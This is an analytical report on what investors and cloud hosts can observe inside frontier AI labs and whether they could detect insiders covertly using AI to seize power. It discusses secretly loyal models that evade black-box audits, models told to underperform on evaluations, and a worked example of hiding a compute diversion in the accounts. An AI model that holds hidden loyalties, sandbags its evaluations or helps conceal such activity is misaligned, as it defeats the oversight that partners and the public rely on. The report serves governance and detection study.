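# What investors and cloud hosts can observe about activity inside a frontier AI lab

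## What a covert seizure is and which outsiders might notice it

A frontier AI lab is a company that develops the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, or Anthropic, which makes Claude. This work requires a very large number of specialised chips and a lot of outside money. By mid-2026 Anthropic had deployed $126.8 billion of capital and generated no cumulative free cash flow, according to the financial data company PitchBook (2026). Investors provide outside money in return for shares. Most of the chips belong to cloud hosts, which own or run data centers and rent out the machines in them. Here, "partner" means an outside investor in a lab or a cloud host that serves one, and several of the largest partners are both.

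A single company can be a lab's investor, cloud host, reseller and competitor, as Google is with Anthropic. Google and Amazon were early investors, and Fortune (2026) expected them to gain more than most from Anthropic's stock-market listing. The public filing for the listing, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), followed in October. Both companies also rent computing power to Anthropic, and PitchBook describes them as both its largest shareholders and its largest revenue counterparties. This is partly because they resell its product. City AM's *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up* notes that many businesses use Claude through Amazon, Google and other clouds. Google also builds rival models, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) named its plan to raise $80 billion for its own AI expansion as a reason Anthropic's lead might not last.

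OpenAI's arrangements are much the same. Microsoft, which for a time had an observer on OpenAI's board, invested in the lab and sold it cloud capacity. ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication on competition policy, reports that the Federal Trade Commission, a US competition regulator, found that Microsoft's investment in OpenAI and Amazon's in Anthropic in effect tied the money to spending on the investor's own cloud. OpenAI has since signed a cloud deal with Amazon, which agreed to invest billions in it. Its data-center venture Stargate brought in Oracle, SoftBank, Microsoft, Nvidia, the chip designer Arm and the Abu Dhabi investment group MGX. Fortune's *AI rivals like OpenAI, Nvidia and Oracle are collaborating to build Stargate* (2025) remarks on how surprising it is that companies that compete with one another, often fiercely, joined forces.

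What a partner can see of the lab depends on its role. A host's equipment measures how hard the rented chips are working, while a shareholder receives accounts. A reseller usually hears of a new model before its customers do, because it has to prepare to sell it. Rivalry limits what a partner sees, since a lab has good commercial reasons to keep its research plans from a competitor such as Google, whether or not anyone inside is planning a covert seizure.

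### Three risk factors

A covert seizure is a secret attempt by people inside a lab to use its AI to gain illegitimate power over the company, a state or society. The idea draws on *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar wrote for Forethought, a research institute concerned with advanced AI. The paper covers how heads of state, military officers and lab executives could overthrow governments using AI that surpasses the best human experts at skills such as weapons design, strategy and hacking. The term "covert seizure" is limited to secret attempts that start inside a lab, but it also includes attempts to take over the company itself.

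In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson argued that secrecy matters more to a lab executive than to a president. A president can openly demand that military AI obey the commander-in-chief, and can claim legal authority to do so. An executive has no such claim and would have to hide the AI's loyalty to them. The lab does start with one advantage, because by default only it has access to its best models. Davidson called the whole threat speculative. The nearest precedents are rich US companies that helped bring down governments in poor countries, as in the original "banana republics".

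One of the three risk factors in Forethought's analysis is an AI workforce loyal to an institution's leaders. Leaders have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and people can refuse, leak or resign. AI systems that simply obey can remove that check without anyone intending it at the outset. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a lab builds a system to replace senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for further ethical limits, but management argues successfully that these would harm productivity. The system would later comply if an executive told it to plant a hidden loyalty in its successor. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) covers the early stage of this change, in which labs hand a growing share of AI research to AI agents.

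A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition in an AI system to serve particular people against its stated purpose. Forethought worries most that a secretly loyal model that helps train the next one could pass the loyalty on, until systems with the same allegiance work in governments and armies. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, a May 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, explains why senior executives and technical leads are unusually well placed to start this process. They have access to the training infrastructure and to models without safety limits, they can bypass monitoring, and their jobs will be among the last that AI takes over.

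The remaining factor is exclusive access to dangerous capabilities. Labs already use models internally for months before release, and Forethought expects the most dangerous abilities, in hacking or military research, to stay unreleased for much longer. Ordinary staff may lose access for good security reasons while the chief executive keeps it. Senior people can also use their influence to get more of the lab's computing power for their own projects.

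These factors reinforce one another, and the result may not look secretive. Forethought describes a scenario in which a company automates its own research, replaces its employees, takes in trillions of dollars in revenue and investment, and fills factories with general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break it up as a monopoly, the chief executive orders the robots to build an army of small drones and uses them against the country's leadership. Investors would have seen nearly all of the company's activity without knowing its purpose.

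### The deterrence argument

Because labs lean so heavily on outsiders, some people conclude that their leaders could not get away with a seizure and so will not attempt one. Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. The lab depends on its partners for money and computing power.
2. The partners would withdraw if they knew of a covert seizure: they would cut off computing power, refuse further money or end their contracts.
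3. The partners would know in time, while withdrawal could still stop the attempt.
4. The lab's leaders expect all of this.

The third premise is the one examined here. The others matter to it because they settle how much a partner's knowledge would be worth.

Labs depend on their investors and cloud hosts today, but those partners also depend on the labs. Kapur's *Up the Stack* describes chipmakers, cloud companies and infrastructure firms that depend on the labs to recoup a projected $4–8 trillion of investment by the early 2030s. A host that cuts off a major lab therefore hurts itself. The labs' dependence may also fade. *Machine Organizations*, an essay on LessWrong, describes a hypothetical OpenAI whose models act in their own interest and wipe out the existing investors. It raises the question of whether customers and suppliers would leave as long as the service continued and the bills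 were paid. Such a company would find it harder to raise money, but it might have enough revenue not to need to. This case counts against the second premise as well as the first, since it suggests that a partner could know of serious wrongdoing and keep doing business with the lab.

By contrast, *On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity* argues that rivals do unite against a grave enough common threat if they have enough time. Its model is the wartime alliance of the United States and the Soviet Union. Early detection would give rivals that time, so even this hopeful view of the second premise depends on the third.

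The fourth premise concerns what leaders believe their partners can see. According to the LessWrong post on secret loyalties, deterrence needs both a credible ability to detect and a credible response. Leaders who overestimate what partners can see might hold back even if the third premise were false, while those who think partners can see nothing would go ahead even if it were true. Davidson gives some reason to expect hesitation. A company considering planting a loyalty could not be sure what tests outsiders would run, what its own employees might look for, or whether someone would go through the training records. Davidson suggests that for most of a period of rapid AI progress, a company assessing this honestly might conclude that it would risk getting caught.

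In that account, however, employees and testers with access to the model do the catching. Forethought's list of who should receive information about a lab's capabilities and use of computing power also leaves out investors and hosts. It includes employees, government officials, legislators from all major parties, AI safety institutes and independent auditors, with academics and journalists where possible. Shareholders come up in an appendix, which proposes a rule that AI should not help executives undermine oversight by the board or shareholders. The deterrence argument therefore gives partners a monitoring role that the most detailed study of the threat does not.

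### What might leave a trace outside the lab

An AI workforce would be visible mainly in staffing and chip use. AI agents working for the lab itself use computing power that could have served customers. The people they replace leave, and a few others may leave because of something they saw but feel unable to explain why they left.

Exclusive access is hard for outsiders to notice because the signs are usually things a lab does not do, such as selling a model it has finished or letting as many employees use it as before. Forethought observed in April 2025 that no rule required labs to disclose publicly what their internal models could do. It added that leaders could tell a secretly loyal model to do badly on evaluations, and even an honest test report would then mislead its readers. A lab's general lead over its competitors is easier to notice. In the discussion under *Speculating on Secret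 Intelligence Explosions*, one reader thought it could be fairly clear to many governments which one or two firms might be making major breakthroughs. Knowing this would help a partner decide which firms to watch, but it would not reveal who inside a firm controls the results.

The table sets out the possible traces in general terms, with the places where a partner might come across each.

| Possible trace | Risk factor behind it | Where a partner might meet it |
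|---|---|---|
| Computing power moved from customers to internal use | AI workforce, exclusive access | A host's measurements; shortages at a reseller |
| Models withheld from release | Exclusive access | Gaps or delays in what a reseller has to offer |
| Fewer staff with access to the best models | Exclusive access, AI workforce | Contact with the lab's engineers; board papers |
| Unexplained departures | Mainly AI workforce | News reports; notices to shareholders |
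| Changed reporting, such as later or thinner accounts | Any of the three | Accounts and board papers |
| A loyalty trained into a model during an ordinary run | Secret loyalty | Almost nowhere |

The last row is the hardest case for the third premise. The training run would have happened anyway, on the same chips and at roughly the same cost. The model comes out on schedule, and nobody has to resign or lose access. Any evidence is inside the lab, in records of the training data, stored copies of the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and logs of what staff asked the lab's AI systems to do. The LessWrong post describes those logs as much more tractable to monitor than the AI systems themselves, but they belong to the lab, and outsiders see them only if the lab agrees or a contract or law requires it to share them.

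*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, also argues that markets and public scrutiny may deal with loyalties that a lab declares openly, but that secret ones are designed to evade such oversight. Researchers can already train secret loyalties into models with public weights and get them past black-box audits, which examine only a model's answers. Loyalties sometimes become visible in use. The paper cites a deployed frontier model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. However, a partner is no better placed to notice such behaviour than any other user.

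### Three tests for a trace

A trace is useful to a partner only if that partner can see it, can tell it from normal business, and gets it early enough to act on it.

A lab's partners don't all see the same things. A cloud host may notice a shift in a data center's load that shareholders never hear about. Large labs also rent from several hosts at once, so each host sees only its own portion of the lab's computing. A fall in use at one site may mean only that the lab has moved work to a competing host.

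The second test is harder to pass because every trace in the table has an innocent explanation, which is usually the right one. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic kept its model Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of the model's skill at hacking, and gave it to selected organisations, including Google and Amazon's cloud division, so that they could secure their software. A withheld model and a small group of users are two of the signs one would expect from exclusive access, but here they came from a safety measure that the lab itself had announced.

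Detection helps only if *D* + *W* < *S*, where *D* is the time from the start of the activity to the partner's first well-founded suspicion, *W* is the time withdrawal takes to have an effect, and *S* is the time from the start until the seizure can no longer be stopped. For a secret loyalty, *D* could be very long. Davidson imagines someone running a newly invented test on a stored model five years after its training. Withdrawal also takes time. Anthropic's lease of computing power at Colossus, a data center that belongs to its rival SpaceX, has a 90-day exit clause on either side, according to InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude*. And *S* may shrink as AI improves. Forethought expects that an advanced system could do a month's thinking in a day, perhaps a year's. At those speeds, each copy of the system could do between seven and ninety years of thinking during a 90-day notice period.

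## What shareholders are entitled to see

Shareholders learn about a lab mostly from documents it has to disclose, and those documents depend on whether the lab is listed on a stock market. Investors in a private lab rely on the contract they signed when they bought their shares, with a right of inspection under state law as a fallback. Once a lab is listed, it publishes reports that anyone can read, and the contractual rights usually lapse.

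Anthropic has recently gone through this change, but OpenAI has not. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, declared Anthropic's registration effective on 18 November 2026, and Anthropic (2026) expected trading to start the next day. OpenAI had filed a confidential draft by June, but Parekh (2026) reported in *AI* in late October that its listing was now expected in 2027. A confidential draft goes to the SEC's staff. Shareholders see a version only when the company publishes one, at least 15 days before it starts marketing the shares. For now, OpenAI's investors get whatever information they negotiated the right to see.

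### Contract rights in a private company

The usual US template for such negotiations is the *Investors' Rights Agreement* from the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), a trade body, which revised it in October 2025. It leaves many numbers blank and puts optional clauses in brackets, so it is a guide to what investors commonly get, not evidence of what any lab has agreed to.

Most information rights belong to "major investors", who hold at least a minimum number of shares that the parties choose. The drafters suggest setting that minimum high enough to avoid burdening the company, but low enough that investors who really need the information receive it. Smaller shareholders get only a count of the company's shares and options, on request and at most once a quarter.

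A major investor receives annual accounts within 180 days of the end of the year and unaudited quarterly accounts within 45 days of the end of the quarter. An optional clause adds monthly accounts within 30 days. The company also sends its annual budget, broken down by month, once the board has approved it. Another optional clause adds a comparison of actual results with the budget and an explanation of any material differences. This is probably the most useful option for noticing a change of direction, but it comes only with the annual accounts, which may arrive six months after the year ends. All of these documents are financial, so an investor would learn what the lab spent but not which models ran on the chips, or for whom.

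Under the inspection clause, a major investor may visit the company's premises, examine its books and records and discuss its affairs with its officers, at the investor's own expense and during business hours. But the company need not create any new material for the visit, and it may withhold anything it honestly and reasonably regards as confidential or as a trade secret. At a frontier lab, that could include training plans, unreleased models and the division of chips between projects, which is most of what an investor worried about a covert seizure would want to see. The company makes the initial decision about what to withhold, and the people making it could include those under suspicion.

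The template also lets a company deny both accounts and inspection to competitors, which can include the partners with the most technical knowledge. It defines a competitor as anyone engaged directly or indirectly in the same business, but exempts financial firms that hold less than 20% of each competitor and have no right to choose its directors. A cloud host that trains its own models, as Google does, would count as a competitor unless the contract named it as an exception. NVCA advises particular caution with strategic investors that may be competitors. Another optional clause withholds non-public technical information from foreign investors to avoid a US national-security review. The investors left with full rights would mostly be domestic financial firms, few of which could interpret a lab's computing records.

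An investor that notices something also has limited freedom to talk about it. Under the confidentiality clause, it may use what it learns only to monitor and make decisions about its investment. It can consult its lawyers and accountants, but the clause has no exception for discussing the information with another partner. If a law or subpoena compels disclosure to an authority, the investor must promptly notify the company, and that notice would warn anyone inside who had something to hide. However, US law protects individuals who report possible securities violations to the SEC, regardless of their contracts.

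These rights end immediately before the company completes a public offering. A company preparing to list may stop sending accounts earlier, 30 to 60 days before the expected filing date, if it reasonably concludes that SEC rules require this. With Anthropic's public filing on 26 October and closing on 20 November, investors on these terms could have gone 55 to 85 days without their usual accounts, although the prospectus would have given them much of the missing information once it appeared.

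### Inspection under Delaware law

Shareholders of a Delaware company such as Anthropic can also inspect company records under Section 220 of the state's General Corporation Law, whether or not their shares carry voting rights. They must have a "proper purpose", meaning one reasonably related to their interest as shareholders, and must send a written demand under oath. If the company refuses or does not reply within five business days, the shareholder can ask the Delaware Court of Chancery to order access.

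Investigating wrongdoing is a proper purpose, but the shareholder must show some evidence from which a court could infer that wrongdoing may have happened. Delaware's courts call this "credible basis" standard the lowest possible burden of proof, but general unease about what a lab is doing with its models doesn't meet it. The statute therefore helps a shareholder investigate an existing suspicion, but does little to help one discover wrongdoing in the first place.

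A dispute over Palantir, the data-analysis company, shows how the contractual and statutory rights can interact. KT4 Partners, an early investor, asked for records under its investors' agreement while Palantir was still private. Palantir then amended the agreement, removing KT4's right to those records, and KT4 sued under section 220 in 2017. Nearly two years later, in January 2019, the Delaware Supreme Court ruled that KT4 could have emails as well as formal board papers, because Palantir had conducted some of the relevant business informally.

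Delaware narrowed the section in March 2025. The amended law lists the records a shareholder can normally obtain:

- the company's charter and bylaws
- three years of shareholder minutes, communications to shareholders and annual accounts
- minutes of the board and its committees, with the materials they received for decisions they took
- questionnaires on the independence of directors and officers, and certain agreements with shareholders

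The demand must describe its purpose and the records with reasonable particularity, and the records must relate specifically to that purpose. Emails and messages are not on the list of records a shareholder can inspect. If a company has no minutes or accounts, a court can order it to produce their functional equivalent. To get any other records, the shareholder must show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that those specific records are necessary and essential. Anyone planning a covert seizure would be unlikely to record the plan in board minutes. Evidence of it is more likely to be in private messages and system logs, and the amendments made the messages much harder to get.

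Before a listing, many investors cannot use section 220, because the template includes a waiver of their rights under it that lasts until the public offering. NVCA explains that major investors have the contractual rights instead. These end at the listing, when the section 220 rights return.

Delaware law also requires a public benefit corporation, such as Anthropic, to send its shareholders a statement at least every two years on how it has promoted its stated public benefit. Anthropic's stated benefit is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI. The company writes the statement, and the law does not require an outside check.

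### What a listed lab has to publish

After listing, a US company files an annual report and three quarterly reports each year, plus a current report, known as an 8-K, whenever certain events occur. The chief executive and finance chief must certify the annual and quarterly reports. Anthropic registered as a "non-accelerated filer", a category that includes newly listed companies of any size. Such companies must file their annual report within 90 days of the end of the year and each quarterly report within 45 days of the end of the quarter. The limits fall to 60 and 40 days once a large company has a longer record of reporting. Because Anthropic's prospectus already included results to the end of September, its first regular report will be the annual report for 2026, due by 31 March 2027.

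The deadlines are tight for a company this large. Anthropic's first public filing, on 26 October, did not include full third-quarter accounts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought 26 days was too short to prepare accounts of the required standard, though some people took the omission for concealment. The figures, still unaudited, followed on 2 November, 33 days after the quarter ended.

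An 8-K is faster, generally due within four business days, but it covers a fixed list of events, including major contracts outside the ordinary course of business, a change of auditor, and the departure of directors and a few top officers. If a director resigns over a disagreement about the company's operations, policies or practices, the company must describe the disagreement. A head of safety research could leave for the same reason without any filing. The list also does not include finishing a model and deploying it only internally.

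Much of the rest depends on materiality. In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the US Supreme Court held that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Court added that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on both its probability and its size. A plan by executives to take over the company or a state would surely be material, even at a low probability. But a company has no general duty to disclose a fact just because it is material. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Court held that an omission violates the main anti-fraud rule's ban on half-truths only if it makes something the company did say misleading.

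More importantly, a disclosure rule depends on people who know the fact and are willing to report it. In a covert seizure, the lawyers and accountants who prepare a lab's filings would probably not know, and the people who did know would already be hiding something far worse than a breach of securities law. The rule gives shareholders a strong claim afterwards, but it might be worth very little by then.

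Filings can still reveal something about risk factors such as an AI workforce. In *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, Rijo (2026) notes that between its first filing and its amendment a week later, Anthropic added a warning that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. This is valuable information about internal deployment, and Anthropic might not have published it so promptly without a prospectus to keep up to date. The warning concerns the speed of research, though, and doesn't show who directs the AI systems or how many employees could see a misuse.

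### Contracts with the important numbers removed

*Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes the 33 exhibits filed with Anthropic's registration statement. They include the charter and bylaws, five financing agreements with Amazon's cloud division, Broadcom and Google, a chip lease, and the agreements that govern the founders' votes and the trust that elects most of the board. Investors can now read terms that only the parties knew before, such as how Broadcom, a chip supplier, accepts notes instead of cash for chip rent.

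Anthropic redacted large parts of the commercial agreements, including the price of each group of chips, the revenue targets behind Google's funding and the amounts of capacity behind Amazon's. SEC rules let a company remove information that is not material and that it treats as private or confidential. An outsider would need the prices and capacity figures to work out how much computing power the lab should have, and so to notice if some of it were missing from the customer business. A competitor would want them just as much, which is reason enough to remove them.

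The missing computing contracts were a larger gap. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, pointed out that more than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but the filing did not break down what it earned through each or what it paid each company. As of 3 November, Anthropic had also not filed its contracts to buy computing power from these companies. It had disclosed some total commitments, such as about $121.3 billion to Google's cloud, but a total spread over several years reveals little about how the lab used its chips in a given month.

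The exhibits also include Anthropic's investors' rights agreement, so anyone can now read the terms on which its private backers received information. If they follow the template, the rights to accounts and inspection lapsed just before the offering closed, and Amazon and Google were left, as shareholders, with the same public reports as anyone holding one share. Zinner (2026) notes in *Anthropic After the IPO* that suppliers also have contractual rights that their shares don't give them, covering matters such as unpaid rent and the milestones that release staged funding. A partner has to learn whether the lab has met a milestone, but the milestones concern revenue, deliveries and capacity.

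### Comparing the lab's filings with its partners'

Many of Anthropic's partners are also publicly listed, so in principle an investor could check Anthropic's account of a deal against the partner's. In *Adding it Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) tried this with the amended prospectus of 10 November and everything the partners had filed with the SEC in 2026. It found 18 commercial ties, counting Google's shareholding and cloud contract separately.

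| Who names the other | Number of ties | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Both Anthropic and the partner | 4 | Amazon, Broadcom, Nscale, SpaceX |
| Only Anthropic | 8 | Nvidia |
| Only the partner | 4 | Akamai |
| Neither | 2 | CoreWeave |

Even the four matches are weaker than they look, because only Amazon named Anthropic in its latest regular report. Broadcom referred to "our customer" and SpaceX referred to "Customer B", while Nscale had not yet filed a regular report.

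Whether a partner names Anthropic depends mainly on how large the supply deal is relative to the partner's revenue. Akamai, which runs a content-delivery network, has a contract worth about $11.6 billion over seven years. The deal equals 39% of Akamai's annual revenue, large enough that Akamai announced it in an 8-K as "no longer immaterial", though Anthropic's prospectus does not name Akamai. Google's cloud contract is about ten times as large in total but only about 4% of the annual revenue of its parent, Alphabet, which refers to Anthropic as "a private company". Amazon is an exception, since it names Anthropic even though the supply deal equals only 1.5% of its revenue.

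The rule makes sense for Alphabet's shareholders, who want to know what affects Alphabet. It works badly for someone trying to add up a lab's computing power, because the richest hosts can supply enormous amounts without the deal being material to them. Cape Fear Advisors does not treat a missing name as a breach, since each company decides internally what it must disclose. Still, an investor could not use public filings to combine the partial views of several hosts.

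### Ownership without votes

Shareholders can sometimes vote for more information than the law requires, but Anthropic's share structure prevents its largest partners from doing so. After the offering, according to Zinner, Amazon held 14.6% of the stock and Google 13.4%, all in Class N shares, which have no vote on general matters. Under SEC rules, only holders of shares that can vote on a proposal may put it on the company's ballot. Amazon and Google, the investors most likely to understand a change in the lab's computing, therefore cannot propose that it publish a breakdown of that computing.

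A company owned by the seven co-founders, who include the chief executive and the president, holds a single Class F share that carries 50.1% of the general vote. Two agreements also give the chief executive the votes of two charities' shares. The general vote fills three of the seven board seats, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, run by financially disinterested trustees, fills the other four. This limits the founders' control, though Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing founders and employees together to overrule the trust. In either case, outside shareholders have no say over who fills most of the board seats.

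Amazon and Google together own 28% of Anthropic, but its prospectus defines principal holders and related persons by voting securities, which the two companies lack. Cape Fear Advisors therefore found Anthropic's largest commercial relationships elsewhere in the document, outside the sections meant to show related parties.

### A worked example: $62.5 million a month

If a lab spends $1.25 billion a month on computing and a few executives move 5% of it, $62.5 million, from serving customers to internal research, the hosts, the chips and the monthly bill all stay the same. That monthly total is realistic, since Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, or about $1.5 billion a month, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).

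If the lab sorts its expenses by purpose, the cost of serving customers falls by $62.5 million and research and development rises by the same amount, so total expenses do not change. Gross profit, which is revenue minus the cost of serving customers, rises as long as the lab loses no sales, so the first visible effect could be that the business looks slightly healthier. If the lab reports all its computing as one expense, as in the Anthropic figure above, that expense does not change.

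Revenue might fall if the chips had been busy. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was 2.08 times its computing costs in the second quarter of 2026, a ratio Anthropic calls compute efficiency. At that ratio, the example lab would earn $2.6 billion a month. If each dollar of computing earned the same amount, moving 5% of its computing would cost the lab $130 million in monthly sales and lower the ratio to 1.98. The loss could be larger, because some computing already goes to research and earns nothing directly. It would be zero if the chips had been idle. Anthropic's ratio had risen from about 0.7 to 2.08 in two quarters, so a fall of 0.1 would be hard to notice among changes that large.

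When a shareholder could first see any of this depends on the reporting rules. The table assumes that the move starts on 1 January and that the company reports as late as the rules allow.

| Document | Latest arrival | Days after the move |
|---|---|---|
| Private company, monthly accounts (optional) | 2 March | 60 |
| Private company, quarterly accounts | 15 May | 134 |
| Newly listed company, quarterly report | 15 May | 134 |
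| Newly listed company, annual report | 31 March of the next year | 454 |
| Private company, annual accounts | 29 June of the next year | 544 |

A listed company files no separate report for its fourth quarter, so a move that began on 1 October might first appear in the annual report six months later. That report would include the October to December figures in a full-year total, and a reader would have to subtract the first three quarters to find them. These dates are the earliest at which the accounts could contribute to *D*, the time to a partner's first well-founded suspicion, and only if the reader understands the change at once.

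A reader of the accounts probably would not notice the move in the example, which comes to $187.5 million over a quarter. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on computing under short-term commitments alone in the third quarter of 2026, according to Rijo, and its revenue grew by 47% from the quarter before. Two sets of accounts can differ by far more than this on the value of the same financial instrument. Cape Fear Advisors found that Amazon valued its Anthropic notes at $146.2 billion as of 30 September, while Anthropic valued them at $130.5 billion. Some difference is normal because the two companies measure from different positions, but the gap is about 250 times the sum that moves each month in the example.

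Labs also have good reasons to shift computing towards research. A new model may be in training, or customers may have used less than expected. About 70% of the value of the seven large infrastructure deals Tully examined is non-cancellable, so the lab pays for that capacity even if customers don't need it, and research is an obvious use for the surplus. Anthropic has also told investors to expect AI to do more of its research, which Mowshowitz describes as the core of its business plan, so investors could see a rising research share as a sign that the plan is working.

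The accounts in the example could be entirely accurate, because the money did go to computing and the computing did go to something the lab classes as research. An auditor would check that the lab divides its costs reasonably, but wouldn't judge what the research was for. The amount would also be too small to need its own explanation. If the lab were Anthropic, it would be about 1% of third-quarter revenue. In 1999 the SEC's staff warned companies not to rely on percentages alone, and said a small misstatement might be material if it concealed an unlawful transaction. That warning would matter to a court that knew the project's purpose. An investor who saw only the change in spending could ask about it, and the lab could truthfully answer that the research is confidential. Under the template's inspection clause, the lab wouldn't have to say more, and a 5% shift in computing is not by itself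 a credible basis for a demand under section 220.

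## What close partners learn from board seats, observers and embedded engineers

Some partners know much more about a lab than its accounts show. They may appoint a director, send an observer to board meetings, receive private sales figures or place engineers in the lab's teams. But people at the lab control most of what these partners learn, and antitrust law discourages close access for partners that build rival models.

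### Directors and observers

A director of a Delaware company may examine its books and records for any purpose reasonably related to the role, a right that Delaware's courts have called "essentially unfettered". Unlike a shareholder, a director needs no evidence of wrongdoing, and a company that refuses must show that the purpose is improper. A director of a frontier lab could therefore ask how it divides its chips between customers and internal work, which unreleased models it runs and who can use them. These would be ordinary questions, because directors have a legal duty to make a good-faith effort to ensure that the company's central risks are reported to the board.

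In *Kalisman v. Friedman* (2013), the Delaware Court of Chancery held that a company generally cannot keep its lawyers' advice from a director unless the director agreed beforehand, the board openly formed a committee without that director, or the director and the company have clearly become opponents. Directors normally leave the room when the board discusses a matter on which they have a conflict of interest. A director who represents an investor can usually share information with that investor unless an agreement forbids it, but owes loyalty to the lab and could not use the lab's secrets to help the investor's rival products.

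An observer has only the rights a contract grants. Under the optional observer clause in NVCA's template, the company invites the investor's representative to all board meetings and gives them the same papers the directors receive. The observer cannot vote or demand documents that the directors did not receive. The company may withhold papers or exclude the observer from a meeting to protect legal advice or trade secrets, to avoid a conflict of interest, or because the investor is a competitor.

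Companies often exclude observers when lawyers speak, because an outsider's presence can remove the advice's legal protection. Boards also meet privately without observers. An inquiry into an executive's conduct would probably involve both lawyers and private sessions, so the observer would miss the most important discussion. Under the template, observer rights and the rights to accounts both end when the company lists its shares.

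### Microsoft's warning in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft had by then committed $13 billion to OpenAI and was its exclusive cloud provider. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) later examined both companies' internal documents to see whether Microsoft had gained control of OpenAI. According to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), the board did not consult Microsoft and told it less than an hour before the public announcement.

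Microsoft's 2019 and 2021 agreements with OpenAI let it appoint a director to OpenAI's board, but it never did, and the 2023 agreements dropped the right. Microsoft also lost an informal link to the board in March 2023, when Reid Hoffman, who had sat on both companies' boards for more than three years, left OpenAI's.

A board seat might not have given Microsoft any more warning. Four of the six board members decided to dismiss Altman without telling him or Brockman, even though Brockman was the chair. Whether they told a Microsoft director would have depended on how far they trusted that person not to warn Altman. An observer would have had less chance of finding out, since the group could talk without calling a formal meeting or circulating papers. A covert seizure would probably be harder to hide than a dismissal, which takes no computing power and very few people, but its planners would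 also have far more reason to hide it.

In the days after Altman's dismissal, the CMA found, Microsoft had very little direct communication with OpenAI's directors and dealt mostly with Altman and other senior staff. By the evening of 19 November, Microsoft had announced that it was hiring Altman. Two days later, OpenAI announced his return and a largely new board. The CMA thought that Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support, but that OpenAI's executives and staff also played important parts. Microsoft's reliance on management would be a serious weakness in a covert seizure, because the executives it normally talks to could be the people it needs to investigate.

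Microsoft gained the right to appoint a non-voting observer to OpenAI's board in December 2023 and gave it up in July 2024, while competition regulators were examining the partnership. A company spokesperson said that Microsoft would still receive information and that OpenAI would hold regular stakeholder meetings. Without an observer, Microsoft would get the information that OpenAI's management chose to present.

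### What OpenAI's directors said they were not told

OpenAI's board said it dismissed Altman because he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Helen Toner, one of the four directors behind the decision, gave examples on the podcast The TED AI Show in May 2024. She said the board had learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 launch from Twitter, that Altman had not told it he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

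OpenAI's account of the dismissal is different. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) notes that an independent review attributed it to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about AI safety. The ChatGPT example also has an innocent explanation, because OpenAI's staff saw the launch as a low-key research preview and did not expect it to become so popular. But it still shows how a board can miss something important without anyone hiding it, because managers decide what is worth reporting and can misjudge it.

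Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist* (2025) describes a case in which the partner knew more than the directors. Microsoft tested the unreleased GPT-4 in India without approval from the two companies' joint safety board. Nobody mentioned the test during a six-hour OpenAI board meeting, and the independent directors found out only because an employee told one of them in the hallway just afterward. Until then, a partner could not have learned about the test by asking those directors.

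### What hosts learn from working with a lab

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) examines Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. It draws on confidential company documents from no later than September 2024. Redactions usually hide which companies a finding concerns. The staff found many of the terms in "at least one" partnership, so any single host may not have had all the access described.

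At least one partnership let the host's executives consult with the lab or advise it, and at least one gave the host advance notice of important decisions. These rights could help the host detect a covert seizure only if the lab's leaders identified a decision as important and told the host about it. At least one partnership also barred the lab from releasing a model through its own service before offering it on the host's cloud. The host would hear early about every release, but the rule did not cover models the lab kept for itself.

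Hosts also received business data. One host received weekly revenue trends and could see how many customers bought model access directly from the lab. At least one contract required the lab to share financial and performance information. Another document described a partnership as a "crystal ball" that showed several years of the lab's infrastructure needs. This helped the host decide what to build and where, but a forecast of total demand does not show how the lab will use the chips.

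Weekly figures could help a host notice a change sooner than a shareholder would. In the earlier example, a lab that moves 5% of its computing to internal research loses $130 million in monthly sales, or $30 million out of about $600 million a week. If its revenue were growing by 47% a quarter, as Anthropic's recently did, or about 3% a week, sales would take about 12 days to recover from the 5% fall. A host might notice the dip within a few weeks, while a shareholder could wait up to 134 days for the first quarterly accounts. But a price cut or a service failure could cause the same dip, and sales would not dip if the chips had been idle.

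The technical access went further, allowing hosts to learn a model's specifications and how the lab developed, tested and deployed it. Several partnerships gave the host access to some of the lab's core technology, in some cases with the right to test or sell it.

Partners gained much of this knowledge through embedded employees. At least one partnership let the companies exchange employees, who could spend most of their time on the other company's teams. One company called these employees "the primary vehicle" for transferring information about technology and intellectual property. Another document described an interest in having senior engineers and data scientists help the partner make models respond faster, improve fine-tuning (further training for particular uses), support training runs and research new model designs. These employees would see the lab's daily work, which board papers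 rarely describe.

### The UK findings on Microsoft, Google and Amazon

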